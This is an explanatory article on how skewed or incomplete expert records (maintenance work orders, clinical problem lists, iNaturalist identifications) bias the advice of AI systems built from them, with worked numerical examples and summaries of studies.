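# Biased AI Advice from Training Data That Only a Few Experts Documented

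## How an expert's records become an AI system's advice

Many AI systems that give advice depend on knowledge that experts have written down. A program that suggests why a machine has failed may rely on repair technicians' notes, and one that grades how ill a patient is may rely on the grades doctors gave to earlier patients. The term *knowledge-based system* covers all such systems, whether they use the expert knowledge as rules, as training labels or as documents to retrieve. A *label* is the answer attached to a case in training data, such as a fault's cause or a patient's severity grade. An *expert annotator* is a person with domain knowledge whose records, labels or ratings are used to build or test a system. Many expert annotators wrote their records for another purpose, such as a job note for the next shift that a developer found useful years later.

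The experts who document their work may not be representative of their field. *Annotator concentration* is the degree to which a small share of annotators supplies most of the labels. *Selective documentation* means that some experts, or some kinds of cases, appear in the records far more often than others. When both are pronounced, the caseloads and habits of a few people shape the advice the AI system gives everyone.

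### One record, from the job to the advice

A technician might visit a packing machine that keeps stopping mid-cycle, find a worn sensor and replace it, after which the machine runs. She then writes up the job or goes on to the next one. If she writes it up, the entry holds a symptom, a cause and perhaps a line about what she tried first.

Months later, a developer collects the entries and may train a model to predict the recorded cause from the symptom. Alternatively, the developer keeps the entries as searchable text, and a language model retrieves them when somebody describes a similar fault. Another technician, perhaps at a site with older machines, then types that a machine stops mid-cycle and reads that the sensor is the likely cause.

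Information is lost at every step, but the loss at the write-up is the hardest to notice later. A colleague can check a wrong entry against the machine, but a job that nobody wrote up leaves no row in the table, and nobody can tell from the table how many such jobs there were. A developer who counts causes in the archive counts only the recorded ones, so the totals may not reflect how often each cause occurred.

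### Rules, labels and documents

Hand-written rules are the oldest of the three ways expert knowledge enters a system. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) describes the procedure. A knowledge engineer interviews an expert, watches the expert work through test cases, and writes down the reasoning in a half-formal language. The engineer then tries to solve the cases by following that text exactly, while the expert points out missing or wrong steps. After several rounds, the text becomes a set of IF-THEN rules. R1, the program the Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure its VAX computers, started with about 750 rules and grew to about 3,500.

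The choice of expert matters a good deal. Bobrow and colleagues advised starting with a single expert and bringing in others after a few rounds, to learn which habits were peculiar to the first. The developers of the Dipmeter Advisor, an oil-exploration program that interprets the tilt of rock layers around a borehole, discovered late that the expert behind their initial knowledge base worked in a very different style from a number of others in the field. Mittal and Dym (1985), in *Knowledge Acquisition from Multiple Experts*, had already observed that such projects often rely on one expert, and set out the advantages of a more diverse group. Some systems, however, were built to capture one person's knowledge. Oravec, in *Canning Knowledge*, recounts that the Campbell Soup Company's 1985 system for judging how long to cook its products was reportedly meant to replace Aldo Cimino, who was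 retiring after forty-four years.

The expert's role is harder to see in training labels. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, contrasts expert systems, which required experts to spend a lot of time and money supplying knowledge, with machine learning, which finds patterns in examples instead. Machine learning does not need experts to supply the rules, but people usually still supply the answers attached to the examples. The spam filter described in the same study, for instance, learns from messages that people have labelled as spam or harmless. In medicine, those people are often clinicians. Standard supervised learning (training a model on labelled examples) assumes that all their labels are correct, and Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical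 decision making*, point out that what counts as the truth then depends on which expert is chosen.

Retrieved documents are the newest route. *Mind the Gap* (Masoero, 2026) examines this route ticket by ticket at Amazon, in the support queue of a service that runs A/B tests (trials of two versions of a product on live users). An AI agent drafted a reply to each ticket from the service's documentation alone, and the engineer on call saw the draft and answered the customer. One user reported that a long analysis job had vanished from the portal. The agent suggested that an automated pipeline had superseded the job, or that the default view was hiding it. This reply was coherent and faithful to the documentation, but it was wrong. The engineer knew that a scheduled patch had reset the host computer mid-job, and that the restarted job had run into a time limit that no document mentioned.

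### Four sources of skew

*Skew* here means a systematic difference between the records and the cases the system will be used on. It has four sources, and any one of them can affect an archive without the others.

If two technicians in ten write up every job and the rest seldom do, those two will have written most of the archive, even if they did a small share of the repairs. This alone may do little to distort a count of what caused the faults, but it becomes serious when the two differ from their colleagues in a way that affects the answer.

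Experts' records reflect which cases they see. A senior technician may get the stubborn faults and a specialist clinic the referred patients, so even an accurate record of their work poorly represents cases in general. Zuiderveen Borgesius, drawing on an analysis by the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, distinguishes this problem from biased labels. If police concentrate on certain neighbourhoods, their files will contain disproportionately many crimes from those neighbourhoods. A model trained on the files will then overestimate crime there, even if every entry is true.

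**Their level bias.** This is one expert's steady tendency to judge higher, lower, more strictly or more leniently than colleagues. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a label as a measurement that consists of the true answer plus an error, and split the error into parts:

label = true answer + difficulty of the case + annotator's stable tendency + momentary noise

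Tiredness and distraction cause momentary noise in an annotator's labels. The annotator's stable tendency, which includes level bias and any lasting lack of expertise, persists from one case to the next. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which five experienced obstetricians each classify the same 20 traces of a fetus's heart rate. The share they call abnormal ranges from 30% to 60%. Differences in caseload cannot explain the gap, since all five classify the same traces. A model that learned from the strictest obstetrician would classify twice as many traces as abnormal as one that learned from the most lenient.

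Experts also differ in ways that depend on the particular case rather than on how strict they are in general. These differences are called *pattern noise*. *Why do reviewers disagree?* analyzed 134,000 reviews of grant applications to four funders and found that disagreement came mostly from how particular reviewers judged particular applications. Adjusting each reviewer's scores for strictness would have left most of the disagreement in place.

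Even diligent experts leave things out of their records, often because colleagues would already know them. Masoero had a panel of three language models compare 192 of the agent's replies with the engineers' own. In 83.9% of the pairs, the engineer made a correct and relevant point that the agent had missed, typically about permissions, whom to escalate to, or the state of the system that day. The documentation contained none of this. Over the 43-day trial, comparing replies helped expose 92 gaps in the documents. For 35 of these gaps, Masoero had the agent answer the original ticket again using the repaired text. Judges who did not know which answer was which preferred the new one 71.4% of the time. The agent itself had not changed, so the old answers were weaker at least partly because of the documents.

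A record can also be missing because an earlier decision prevented anyone from observing the outcome. Statisticians use the term *selective labels* for data in which human choices determine which outcomes are observed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates this with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail until trial, nobody will learn what that defendant would have done on release, which is what a risk-assessment tool is supposed to predict. Similarly, if a technician replaces a whole unit without opening it, there is no record of what was wrong inside it.

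### An invented repair archive

Records can be heavily skewed even when every one of them is correct. Suppose a company has ten technicians who together handle 1,000 repairs with the same symptom. The fault has two possible causes, A and B. Two careful technicians handle 200 of the jobs and record them all. The other eight handle 800 and record one in ten.

| | Jobs | Cause A | Cause B | Records | Records of A | Records of B |
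|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful pair | 200 | 160 | 40 | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Other eight | 800 | 290 | 510 | 80 | 29 | 51 |
| All ten | 1,000 | 450 | 550 | 280 | 189 | 91 |

Cause A accounts for 45% of the jobs but for 189 of the 280 records, or 67.5%. Bayes' rule gives the same figure and shows where it comes from. A job with cause A had a 42% chance of entering the archive (189 of 450), while the chance for any job at all was 28% (280 of 1,000). So

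P(A | recorded) = P(A) × P(recorded | A) / P(recorded) = 0.45 × 0.42 / 0.28 = 0.675.

The bias comes from the ratio 0.42 / 0.28, which multiplies cause A's true share by one and a half. A job with cause B had only about a 17% chance of being recorded.

A very simple adviser that learns from the archive to name the most frequent cause will always answer A, and it will be right in 45% of jobs. With complete records, it would always answer B and be right in 55%. The harm also falls unevenly. A is correct in 80% of the careful pair's own jobs, but in only 36% of those done by their eight colleagues, who do most of the work and have the most use for advice.

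A test would not catch this if the developer also draws the test cases from the archive, which is the natural thing to do. Measured against those records, the adviser that always recommends A scores about 67.5%, and the better one that always recommends B scores 32.5%. Based on these scores, the developer would pick the wrong adviser.

The archive was skewed only because the pair both recorded a larger share of their jobs than the others and saw a different mix of faults. If the pair had met A in 45% of their jobs, like the company as a whole, A would also have made up 45% of the archive, even though most of the entries were theirs. The same would be true if everyone had recorded an equal share of their jobs, even one in ten. The bias can also be corrected without more writing. If each entry carries the technician's name, a model can learn to answer A for the pair and B for the rest, which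 is right in 670 of the 1,000 jobs. Someone who knows the recording rates can also reweight the archive.

### Why a larger archive does not help

Collecting more data is the usual remedy for unreliable data, and it works when the errors are random. If each technician had tossed a coin to decide whether to record a job, the archive might have held too many As, but the surplus would have tended to shrink as the number of jobs grew. The clinical simulations in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) cover both random and selective recording. In one, every case has the same 50% chance of having its label recorded. In the others, the chance depends on the case, so either the hard cases or the easy ones get labels more often.

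The repair archive belongs with the second situation. With ten times as many jobs, 10,000 jobs would yield 2,800 records, of which 1,890 would name cause A, and the share would still be 67.5%. But the result would look more precise. Someone who mistook the records for a random sample would calculate a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points for the smaller archive and about 1.7 for the larger. The true value, 45%, is far outside both margins.

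*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) reports this pattern on a national scale. A survey that recruited through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week on COVID-19 vaccination. By May 2021, it overestimated the share of American adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points compared with the official count. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round was 14 points too high. An online panel of about 1,000 people, recruited from a random sample of postal addresses, was off by 4.2 points. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports a second case, in India, where a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents had an average error of 37% and one with 2,700 had an average error of 14%.

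The American study also gives an exact formula for the error of an average. In words, it is the product of three quantities:

error = correlation between being recorded and the value itself × √((N − n) / n) × spread of the values

where N is the size of the population and n the number of records. For the repair archive the correlation between "has cause A" and "got recorded" is 0.282, the middle term is √(720 / 280) = 1.604, and the spread (the standard deviation) is 0.497. The product is 0.225, precisely the gap between 67.5% and 45%. Ten times as many jobs raise N and n together, so no term moves. Only a larger share of jobs on record, or a weaker link between the cause and the recording, would help.

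Bradley and colleagues also calculate how small a random sample could be and still be as accurate. For the Facebook survey in April 2021, it was fewer than ten people. For the repair archive, it is about five jobs. A manager who picked five jobs at random and asked what had been wrong would, on average, estimate A's share about as accurately as by counting all 280 records, or all 2,800.

Adding experts runs into a similar limit if the experts resemble one another. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) works out what happens when a panel averages its judgments. Independent noise shrinks as members join, but bias shrinks only as far as the members' biases differ. If k judges have biases that correlate at ρ, they remove as much bias as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges would. Twelve judges trained so alike that ρ is 0.9 therefore remove only as much bias as 1.1 independent judges.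 Their averaged noise falls to 0.29 of one member's, so the panel is far more consistent than a single judge but almost as biased. A British medical school ran into this problem in the 1980s, when it used its earlier admission files to build a program that sorted applicants. Zuiderveen Borgesius reports that the program reproduced the selectors' bias against women and people with an immigrant background. More years of files from the same selectors would have contained more of the same bias.

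### What agreement between experts can reveal

Developers commonly check labels by having two experts label the same cases and measuring how well they agree. Raw agreement flatters them, because two people who guessed would agree some of the time. *Kappa* corrects for this: it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement that chance would give. Vanbelle and colleagues work it out for two of their five hypothetical obstetricians:

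| | Second: abnormal | Second: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: abnormal | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| First: normal | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

The two agree on 6 + 11 = 17 traces of 20, or 0.85. The first calls 30% of traces abnormal and the second 45%. If each handed out verdicts at random but at those rates, they would both say "abnormal" with probability 0.30 × 0.45 and both say "normal" with probability 0.70 × 0.55, which adds up to 0.52. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most there could be:

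kappa = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69.

Other definitions of chance give 0.70 or 0.68 here. On the scale that Sylolypavan and colleagues use, 0.60 to 0.79 is moderate agreement and 0.80 to 0.90 is strong.

The table shows that in all three disagreements, the second obstetrician said "abnormal" where the first said "normal". That looks like level bias, although three cases are too few to be sure. Kappa doesn't reveal this pattern, because it would have been practically the same, 0.68, if two disagreements had gone one way and one the other.

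Whether an annotator's errors are random or systematic matters a great deal for a model trained on the labels. In 2008, Reidsma and Carletta simulated both kinds of error in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*. They generated 3,000 cases with known true labels and corrupted the labels as a human annotator might. They then trained a neural network on 2,000 of the cases and tested it on the other 1,000, once against the corrupted labels and once against the true ones. When the errors were random, the network mostly did not learn them, even at very low kappa, and it scored better against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. In a second set of runs, the simulated annotator overused one label, and the network learned to overuse it too. At lower values of kappa, its measured accuracy was then higher than its real accuracy, because the test labels contained the same mistake. When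 the true link between features and labels was weak, this inflation could occur even above a kappa of 0.8, which many researchers in the field treated as a guarantee of sound data.

Reidsma and Carletta therefore recommend looking at the form of the disagreement, for instance by testing whether the two annotators' labels are still related on the cases where they differ. That helps only if the annotators do differ. Suppose the careful pair in the repair archive misrecorded 10 of their 40 B jobs as A, perhaps because both write down the part they replaced first. The archive would then hold 199 records of A and 81 of B, and A's share would rise from 67.5% to about 71%. If they had also misrecorded 10 A jobs as B, the errors would have cancelled in the count. Checking one careful technician against the other would not reveal the errors, since they share the habit and agree. The adviser that always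 answers A would now match 71% of the archive's records, but it would still be right in 45% of jobs.

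## Repair logs and patient problem lists that only some staff fill in

Developers reuse technicians' repair logs and doctors' lists of their patients' conditions to build AI advisers. Both kinds of record have large gaps. Researchers have measured how unevenly doctors fill in these lists, but for repair logs there is evidence only of the gaps, not of who left them.

### What a work order contains

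A *work order* authorises a maintenance job and records what the technician did. Companies store work orders in maintenance software, usually with a few coded fields (the machine or system, the type of maintenance, the action taken, sometimes the cause) and some free text. The type field separates *corrective* work, which repairs a fault, from *preventive* work, which technicians do on a schedule to prevent faults.

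Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2026), in *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, examined 16,316 maintenance records covering about nine years from 280 turbines on 31 onshore wind farms. Of these records, 1,251 had no system code and at least 1,350 had an empty action field. One record listed the system as "hydraulic systems" and the type as "corrective" but left the action blank, while its free text mentioned new pads for the main brake. A person reading the record can work out what happened, but a program that counts actions will miss the job.

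*Plant Memory* (Raj, 2026) describes similar defects in one month of work orders from a rice processing unit. The short description is limited to 40 characters, so a bearing change on an elevator becomes "Parb.- Dryer elevator brg chng". Most orders listed the parts and their cost but left out the symptom, the cause and the action. Some bearing and belt replacements were tagged "preventive", while comparable jobs were tagged "corrective". One elevator had three orders within the month, for a bearing, a sprocket and "general maintenance", and nothing linked them as one recurring problem.

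One month of data from one plant is weak evidence of how common these defects are, but other industries have them too. *Cleaning Maintenance Logs with LLM Agents for Improved Predictive Maintenance* (Dimidov, Hawlader and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2017 study of Finnish manufacturers whose technicians often omitted the codes for component, reason and action.

A wrong tag can keep a job out of the data entirely. The wind turbine archive contains only work orders tagged "corrective" or "predictive" (work prompted by signs of a coming failure). If a technician had tagged a bearing replacement "preventive", as happened at the rice plant, the archive would not have included the job, and no later cleaning could have recovered it.

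### How the fullest tickets come to dominate the advice

A troubleshooting assistant that retrieves past tickets works in three steps, and detailed tickets have an advantage at each. It first turns every ticket into searchable text. In Raj's system, this text combines the description, symptom, technician's remarks and recorded cause, so an empty field adds no words.

When somebody describes a fault, the program ranks the old tickets by the words they share with the description. Raj uses BM25, a standard search formula that gives more weight to rare words and marks down long documents. Each shared word adds

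rarity × 2.2 × f / (f + 1.2 × (0.25 + 0.75 × L))

to a ticket's score, where f is the number of times the word occurs in the ticket and L is the ticket's length divided by the average length.

Suppose a technician searches for "dryer elevator noise tripping". One old ticket consists of "dryer elevator bearing change". Another has 20 words, including each search word once and the cause of the fault. Assume the average ticket has 12 words and every word has a rarity of 1. Each shared word then adds 1.375 to the short ticket's score and 0.786 to the long one's. The short ticket shares two words and scores 2.75, while the long one shares four and scores 3.14, so the detailed ticket comes first despite the penalty for length. In a real log its lead would probably be larger, because few technicians record symptoms, so a word like "noise" is rarer than "elevator" and counts for more.

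Finally, a language model reads the highest-ranked tickets and drafts an answer. The short ticket would not have given the model a cause even if the search had returned it, because it lists only a part. Any cause in the answer must come from the tickets of people who wrote one down, or from the model's general knowledge.

Some assistants also count past causes. Raj's program scores each cause by adding up the earlier failures attributed to it and dividing by the total for all failures with a recorded cause. If an elevator has failed 12 times, and one technician wrote "misalignment" for three of the failures but nobody recorded a cause for the other nine, misalignment scores 3 / 3 = 1. The program rates it "high" because three explained failures are enough to avoid a warning about sparse evidence. It lists the number of unexplained failures next to the answer, which should make a careful reader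 suspicious. If a machine has fewer than three explained failures, the program adds those of similar machines at half weight, so well-documented machines supply the causes for poorly documented ones.

Multiple write-ups of the same job can distort the count further. In the wind turbine study, a language model labelled 101 work orders "replace gearbox", which seemed too many to the turbines' operator. Malyi and colleagues read all 101. They classed 48 as the main account of a replacement and 34 as further or possibly duplicate accounts. Nine described replacements that were only planned or suggested, and the other ten concerned related work or were unclear. An assistant that counted all 101 work orders would have more than doubled the number of gearbox replacements.

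A few technicians may plausibly write most of the entries in repair logs, but these studies do not measure how many each technician wrote, so we don't know how much this contributes to these problems. As in the invented repair archive, it would distort a count of causes only if the technicians who wrote most also saw a different mix of faults. Raj observes that diagnostic knowledge tends to stay with senior technicians and leave when they do, which suggests one way this could happen. If senior technicians handle the difficult faults and write little, those faults will be scarce in the archive.

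### What a language model can restore

Language models can now read a whole archive cheaply and fill in its empty fields. Malyi and colleagues spent $369 to process all 16,316 records. The result can be complete only if the missing information is still somewhere in the data.

Dimidov and colleagues tested six models on vehicle repair logs they had generated and then damaged on purpose. Each set had 210 records. Thirty were clean, and the other 180 were split evenly among six defects, such as a misspelt category, an empty field or a wrong end date. Each model could consult a vehicle register, a catalogue of repair operations and daily odometer readings, and then had to accept, reject or correct the record.

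GPT-5 restored every missing value, and the cheaper gpt-oss-120b restored 99.3%. They could do this because the researchers, when making the logs, had told a language model to name the component and the activity in every work description, so an empty component field sat beside a sentence like "Replaced brake pads." The test shows that models are good at copying a fact from the text into the right field, but it included no records where the text lacked the fact.

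None of the six models corrected any of the wrong end dates, even though the odometer readings gave evidence of when the vehicle was back on the road. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better, because the evidence was in the database. But if a technician never wrote down what was wrong inside a gearbox, even a better model can at most infer a likely cause from alarms, sensor readings and spare parts.

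Real logs are often less informative than the synthetic ones. Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2025) selected just over 400 informative turbine records for an earlier comparison of language models, *A Comparative Benchmark of Large Language Models*, and acknowledged that many real records contain too little meaning to classify. They scored each model mainly by how well its labels matched another model's, so the scores measure agreement more than correctness.

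The 2026 wind turbine study used the full archive, including the uninformative records. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each record and proposed labels. The researchers accepted a label only if the model reported high confidence and did not flag the record for human review. This filled 1,350 empty action fields but recovered only 496 of the 1,251 missing system codes. The *failure mode*, or how a part failed, remained unresolved in 3,441 records (21%).

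None of those 3,441 records was blank, and half had 20 words or more. Many of the least informative ones reported that an alarm had stopped the turbine or contained phrases like "work completed" or "see details". A manager who checked only whether technicians had filled in the text field would have found nothing wrong.

One of the researchers then compared the final labels of 800 randomly chosen records with the original text and approved 94.8% of the system codes, 87.3% of the maintenance types, 85.6% of the actions and 77.5% of the failure mode outcomes. These approval rates differ from ordinary accuracy rates because only one person reviewed the labels, and that person accepted any system code or maintenance type the model had left unchanged unless the text clearly contradicted it. Where the model had changed the maintenance type, the reviewer approved only 64.9% of the changes, so the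 confusion between "preventive" and "corrective" is hard to fix afterwards.

The model was sometimes too cautious. The reviewer agreed with only 79 of the 169 records in the sample that it had marked as unresolved. In the others, the text supported at least a broad answer or showed that nothing had failed. If the same proportion holds for the whole archive, about 1,600 of the 3,441 unresolved records really lacked the information, or roughly one in ten of all records. The model was also sometimes too specific. The reviewer rejected 70 of the 570 failure modes that the model named. For example, one work order described an alarm and an improvement after a replacement, which pointed to a defective generator bearing, but the model labeled the failure as a particular kind of metal fatigue.

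The causes that the model supplied are the least reliable part of the enriched archive. The brake pad record is an example:

| Field | Original record | After processing |
|---|---|---|
| System | Hydraulic systems | Drive train brake |
| Action | Empty | Replace brake pads |
| Failure mode | Not given | Pads worn or degraded by heat |
| Possible cause | Not given | Normal wear, accelerated by repeated braking and heat |

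The technician had written only that the pads were degraded and had been replaced. The system and action added to the record follow from that note, but the added cause does not. The model had earlier written a profile of each failure mode from a batch of records and general engineering knowledge, and a record with little text could inherit the causes in its profile. The 800-record check did not cover these causes. Someone searching the enriched archive would therefore find a plausible cause attached to a job the technician had described briefly, although that cause may have come from jobs that other people had described more fully. The researchers kept links to the original text, so an engineer who doubts a cause can check it.

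Raj's evaluation shows more clearly how many causes can be recovered, because Raj generated the work orders and knew the true causes. The 400 synthetic orders imitated the defects of the real ones. The cause column was filled in for about half of the breakdowns and a fifth of the other failures. Hand-written rules, which also searched the technicians' remarks, found a cause for 62% of the failures, and every cause they found was correct. Adding a language model produced one more correct cause.

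Raj tested a program that finds causes in the remarks, using 28 questions about the usual cause of a recurring fault. The program answered 23 correctly, compared with 15 for taking the most frequent entry in the cause column. In three of its five errors, it gave normal wear as the cause when the real cause was poor lubrication or moisture. In two of those three cases, the most frequent entry in the column was "life over", so the records were misleading. Raj considers the results optimistic because the program's vocabulary was written alongside the generator that produced the test data.

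The language model also added errors by taking the "preventive" tag literally and classifying real failures as planned work. When Raj let it override the rules, 99 failures disappeared from the data and the share of correct answers fell from 82.1% to 75.0%. Raj then changed the design so that a person reviews any entry on which the model and the rules disagree.

### Problem lists and who writes them

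A *problem list* is the running list of a patient's conditions in the medical record. The American physician Lawrence Weed proposed it in the 1960s. A doctor who has never met the patient will often read it first. Hospital software also uses it, for example to identify patients whose doctors should get reminders about diabetes care. Nair, Bekker and colleagues (2026) reviewed 103 studies in *Current state of electronic problems lists in primary care* and found that hospitals and clinics increasingly rely on problem lists for decision support and AI tools.

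Many patient problem lists are incomplete. *Clinician attitudes toward and use of electronic problem lists* (Wright, Maloney and Feblowitz, 2011) examines a Boston hospital network where coronary artery disease was on the lists of only 59% of the patients who had it. The figure was 62% for diabetes and 51% for high blood pressure. The problem has persisted. Nair and colleagues report that lists typically omit 30% to 50% of relevant chronic conditions.

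There are figures on who fills in problem lists, though not on who fills in repair logs. At one Boston academic medical centre, primary care providers added 82.3% of the problems recorded for a random sample of 100,000 patients between 2002 and early 2010, although they wrote only 40.4% of the notes. They added about 14 new problems per 100 notes, compared with about two per 100 notes everywhere else. Patients with a primary care provider at the centre had an average of 4.7 problems on their lists, compared with 1.5 for other patients. Some of this difference is expected, because a primary care doctor looks after the whole patient, while a surgeon may see the same person for a single operation.

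Individual doctors also differ widely. OR Manager's *Variation in physicians' EHR documentation linked to patient safety* (2019) summarises a University of Michigan study of 170,332 patient encounters with 809 physicians in 237 practices. For the problem list, the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half) was 73.1%, and 70.1% of the variation was between individual physicians. Personal habit therefore matters, but these figures do not measure the share of all entries that came from the most active few doctors.

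These differences matter if a developer takes labels from the list. The simplest approach is to treat every unlisted condition as absent. At the Boston network's rate, 410 of every 1,000 patients with coronary artery disease would then enter the training data labeled as not having it. These errors would probably be more common among patients whose primary care doctor works elsewhere. A model could then learn that having a primary care doctor at the hospital is a sign of illness, when it is partly a sign that somebody keeps the list up to date. A study of 1,596 male veterans, included in the review by Nair and colleagues, found that problem lists were a poor guide to patients' other major illnesses and often led automated tools to wrong conclusions.

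A complete problem list may also improve a patient's care directly. Wright and colleagues cite a study of patients with weak heart function in which 92.2% of those with heart failure on their list received a recommended type of drug, compared with 76.6% of the others. The listing may have prompted the prescription, or thorough doctors may be more likely both to list the condition and to prescribe the drug.

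### Why people leave the record unfinished

Wright and colleagues spent 264 hours observing and interviewing 63 clinicians to find out why patient problem lists were so poor. Some clinicians updated the list constantly, others only read it, and a few had never heard of it.

Clinicians often said they lacked time to keep the list. One ear, nose and throat specialist said it "would add 3 hours to my day". Clinicians also disagreed about whose job it was. Many specialists left the list to the primary care doctor, even for conditions in their own field, while many primary care doctors thought specialists shared the responsibility. Many clinicians were reluctant to change or remove a colleague's entry. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues also studied how primary care, hospital, specialist and emergency doctors differed in what they thought the list was for.

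Some of the missing information was in another part of the record. Many clinicians in Boston kept their own list inside their visit notes, and some kept one on paper. Becker's Hospital Review's *Variations in physician EHR documentation risk patient safety, cause inefficiencies* attributes the differences in the Michigan study partly to personal preference and partly to software with several places to enter the same information. A developer who extracts only the official list will count doctors who recorded the information elsewhere as having recorded nothing.

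The person who writes an entry often gets little from it, because it mainly helps whoever sees the patient next. Clinicians in the Boston study were more willing to add a condition when they got something in return, such as a useful reminder, a performance payment or better billing. These incentives produce more entries, but they favour the conditions that carry a reward. One infectious disease doctor suspected colleagues of padding the list for billing. Others had seen colleagues deliberately misspell an entry, as in "diabetees", to stop the software from sending reminders. A doctor would still understand the entry, but a program searching for the diabetes code would not find it.

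Some clinicians had stopped updating problem lists because they found them too incomplete to trust. This made the lists worse and led others to give up as well, which Wright and colleagues call a "tragedy of the commons". They found the opposite in a midwifery practice, where a midwife said of the list that "it has to be accurate - we rely on it". Clinicians in obstetrics regularly depend on one another's entries because the one on duty often meets a patient for the first time when she is already in labour, and needs an accurate account of the pregnancy.

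Even conscientious doctors may disagree about what belongs on a patient's problem list. Holmes, Brown and colleagues asked clinicians at two Boston hospitals 20 short questions about invented patients (*Healthcare provider attitudes towards the problem list in an electronic health record*, 2012). They collected 111 questionnaire responses and eight usable interviews. Of the respondents, 96% would list chest pain that remained unexplained after a full examination, but only 36% would list a patient's fear of doctors. They split evenly on whether to add a hospital stay for a heart attack when the underlying heart disease was already on the list.

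One doctor in the interviews would readily list symptom-free asthma for a young, healthy patient but would be less likely to list it for an older patient with a long list. This is a sensible way to keep a list readable, but it makes mild asthma more likely to be missing from the lists of patients who have many other illnesses. A model trained on these lists could wrongly learn that mild asthma is rare in such patients.

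Holmes and colleagues found that age, experience and specialty explained little of the variation in the answers. The finding about specialty is weak, because only nine respondents said they were specialists. The questionnaire also measured opinions rather than behaviour. 78% said that a lung specialist who diagnoses asthma should add it to the list, yet specialists at the Boston centre added few problems of any kind. About three quarters of the respondents worked in primary care, so most were saying what someone else should do.

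Technicians may have similar reasons for leaving fields empty, but the maintenance researchers did not interview them about it. Raj's system is designed to save them time by asking only about the most important gaps. If the same fault recurs on a machine and fewer than half of the cases have a reliable cause, the program generates a question and suggests asking the technician who worked on those orders most often. This could fill important gaps, but it also increases that technician's influence. When ranking causes, the program counts a verified answer as much as two verified work orders. Raj has not yet tested whether technicians would answer and describes their participation as the main operational risk.

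Doctors have responded well to a similar approach. *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* describes software that searches the rest of a patient's record for problems missing from the problem list. If a patient takes metformin, a diabetes drug, and has a high blood sugar result, but diabetes isn't on the list, the software alerts the doctor. In an earlier trial at a single site, these alerts increased additions to the list by 300% for the 17 conditions they covered. They work only for conditions that show up in prescriptions, test results or bills. A family history of breast cancer, which 76% of the respondents to Holmes and colleagues would list, may not appear in any of these.

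## iNaturalist: species identifications made mostly by about 2,000 people

iNaturalist is a website and app, run by a non-profit, where people post photographs or sound recordings of wild organisms and other users name the species. The site stores a username with every label, so it is possible to count how many each person wrote, which could not be done for the technicians in the maintenance studies. In September 2024, iNaturalist had over 200 million observations from 3.3 million observers (Mason, Mesaglio and colleagues, 2025, *iNaturalist accelerates biodiversity research*). Its computer vision model, trained on users' photographs and identifications, suggests names for new pictures.

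### From a photograph to a suggested name

An *observation* is a record of one organism at one place and time. The person who posts it usually gives a first identification, from their own knowledge or by choosing one of the model's suggestions. Other users can agree, propose another species, or give a broader name such as a genus or family.

An observation becomes "research grade" when its date, location and other details meet the site's criteria, at least two people have identified it, and more than two-thirds of them agree on the species, so two out of three is not enough. Anyone can submit an identification, and Callaghan, Campbell and colleagues note in *Guidelines and best practices for the scientific use of global iNaturalist data* that experts get no extra weight. Every week, iNaturalist exports the research-grade records with suitable licences to the Global Biodiversity Information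 Facility, a database that many ecologists use.

Equal votes make a mistake much easier to confirm than to correct. If nobody withdraws an identification, the two-thirds rule gives these numbers:

| People who gave the wrong name | Correct votes that end its research grade | Correct votes that make the right name research grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 3 | 11 |

One knowledgeable person can therefore cast doubt on a new misidentification but cannot correct it alone. In the forum discussion *Accuracy Experiment*, a user who specialises in disputed records describes calling in one identifier after another until more than two-thirds agree on the right name.

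The model learns from these same records. According to iNaturalist's *Which taxa are included in the computer vision suggestions?*, a species needs at least 60 observations and 100 photographs for the model to include it, and training uses at most five photographs from each observation. The observations need not be research grade, although iNaturalist gives priority to those that match the community's identification. According to a January 2026 post on the platform's blog (loarie, 2026), the model covered over 110,000 *taxa* (species or other named groups), twice as many as in 2022.

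### A small group of specialists

Campbell, Barve and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the Identifiers*, analysed all records up to the end of 2021 and found that the top 1% of participants, about 2,000 people, had made 75% of the identifications. Callaghan, Mesaglio and colleagues (2022), in *The benefits of contributing to the citizen science platform iNaturalist as an identifier*, counted 2.5 million users in January 2022. Of these, 92% only posted observations, 7% both posted and identified, and less than 1% only identified.

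Observing is concentrated too. The top 1% of some 2.5 million observers, about 25,000 people, made about 62% of the observations. That group is more than ten times the size of the one that made three quarters of the identifications.

This concentration could be a good thing. Campbell and colleagues also ranked participants by how specialised they were in particular groups of organisms, and the most specialised quarter made 84% of the identifications. The work may be concentrated because people identify the groups they know well, such as beetles. If so, spreading it more evenly would give many records to people who know less about the organisms.

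One specialist can make a difference. In July 2020, a user in Canada posted a photograph of a damaged elm leaf. Within eight hours, Charley Eiseman, an expert on the traces insects leave on plants, suggested the photograph might be the first North American record of the elm zigzag sawfly, an invasive pest from eastern Asia. Canadian officials visited the site and collected specimens. Callaghan and colleagues, who describe the case in their appeal for more identifiers, suspect that thousands of similar discoveries have gone unnoticed because nobody with the right knowledge has looked at the photographs.

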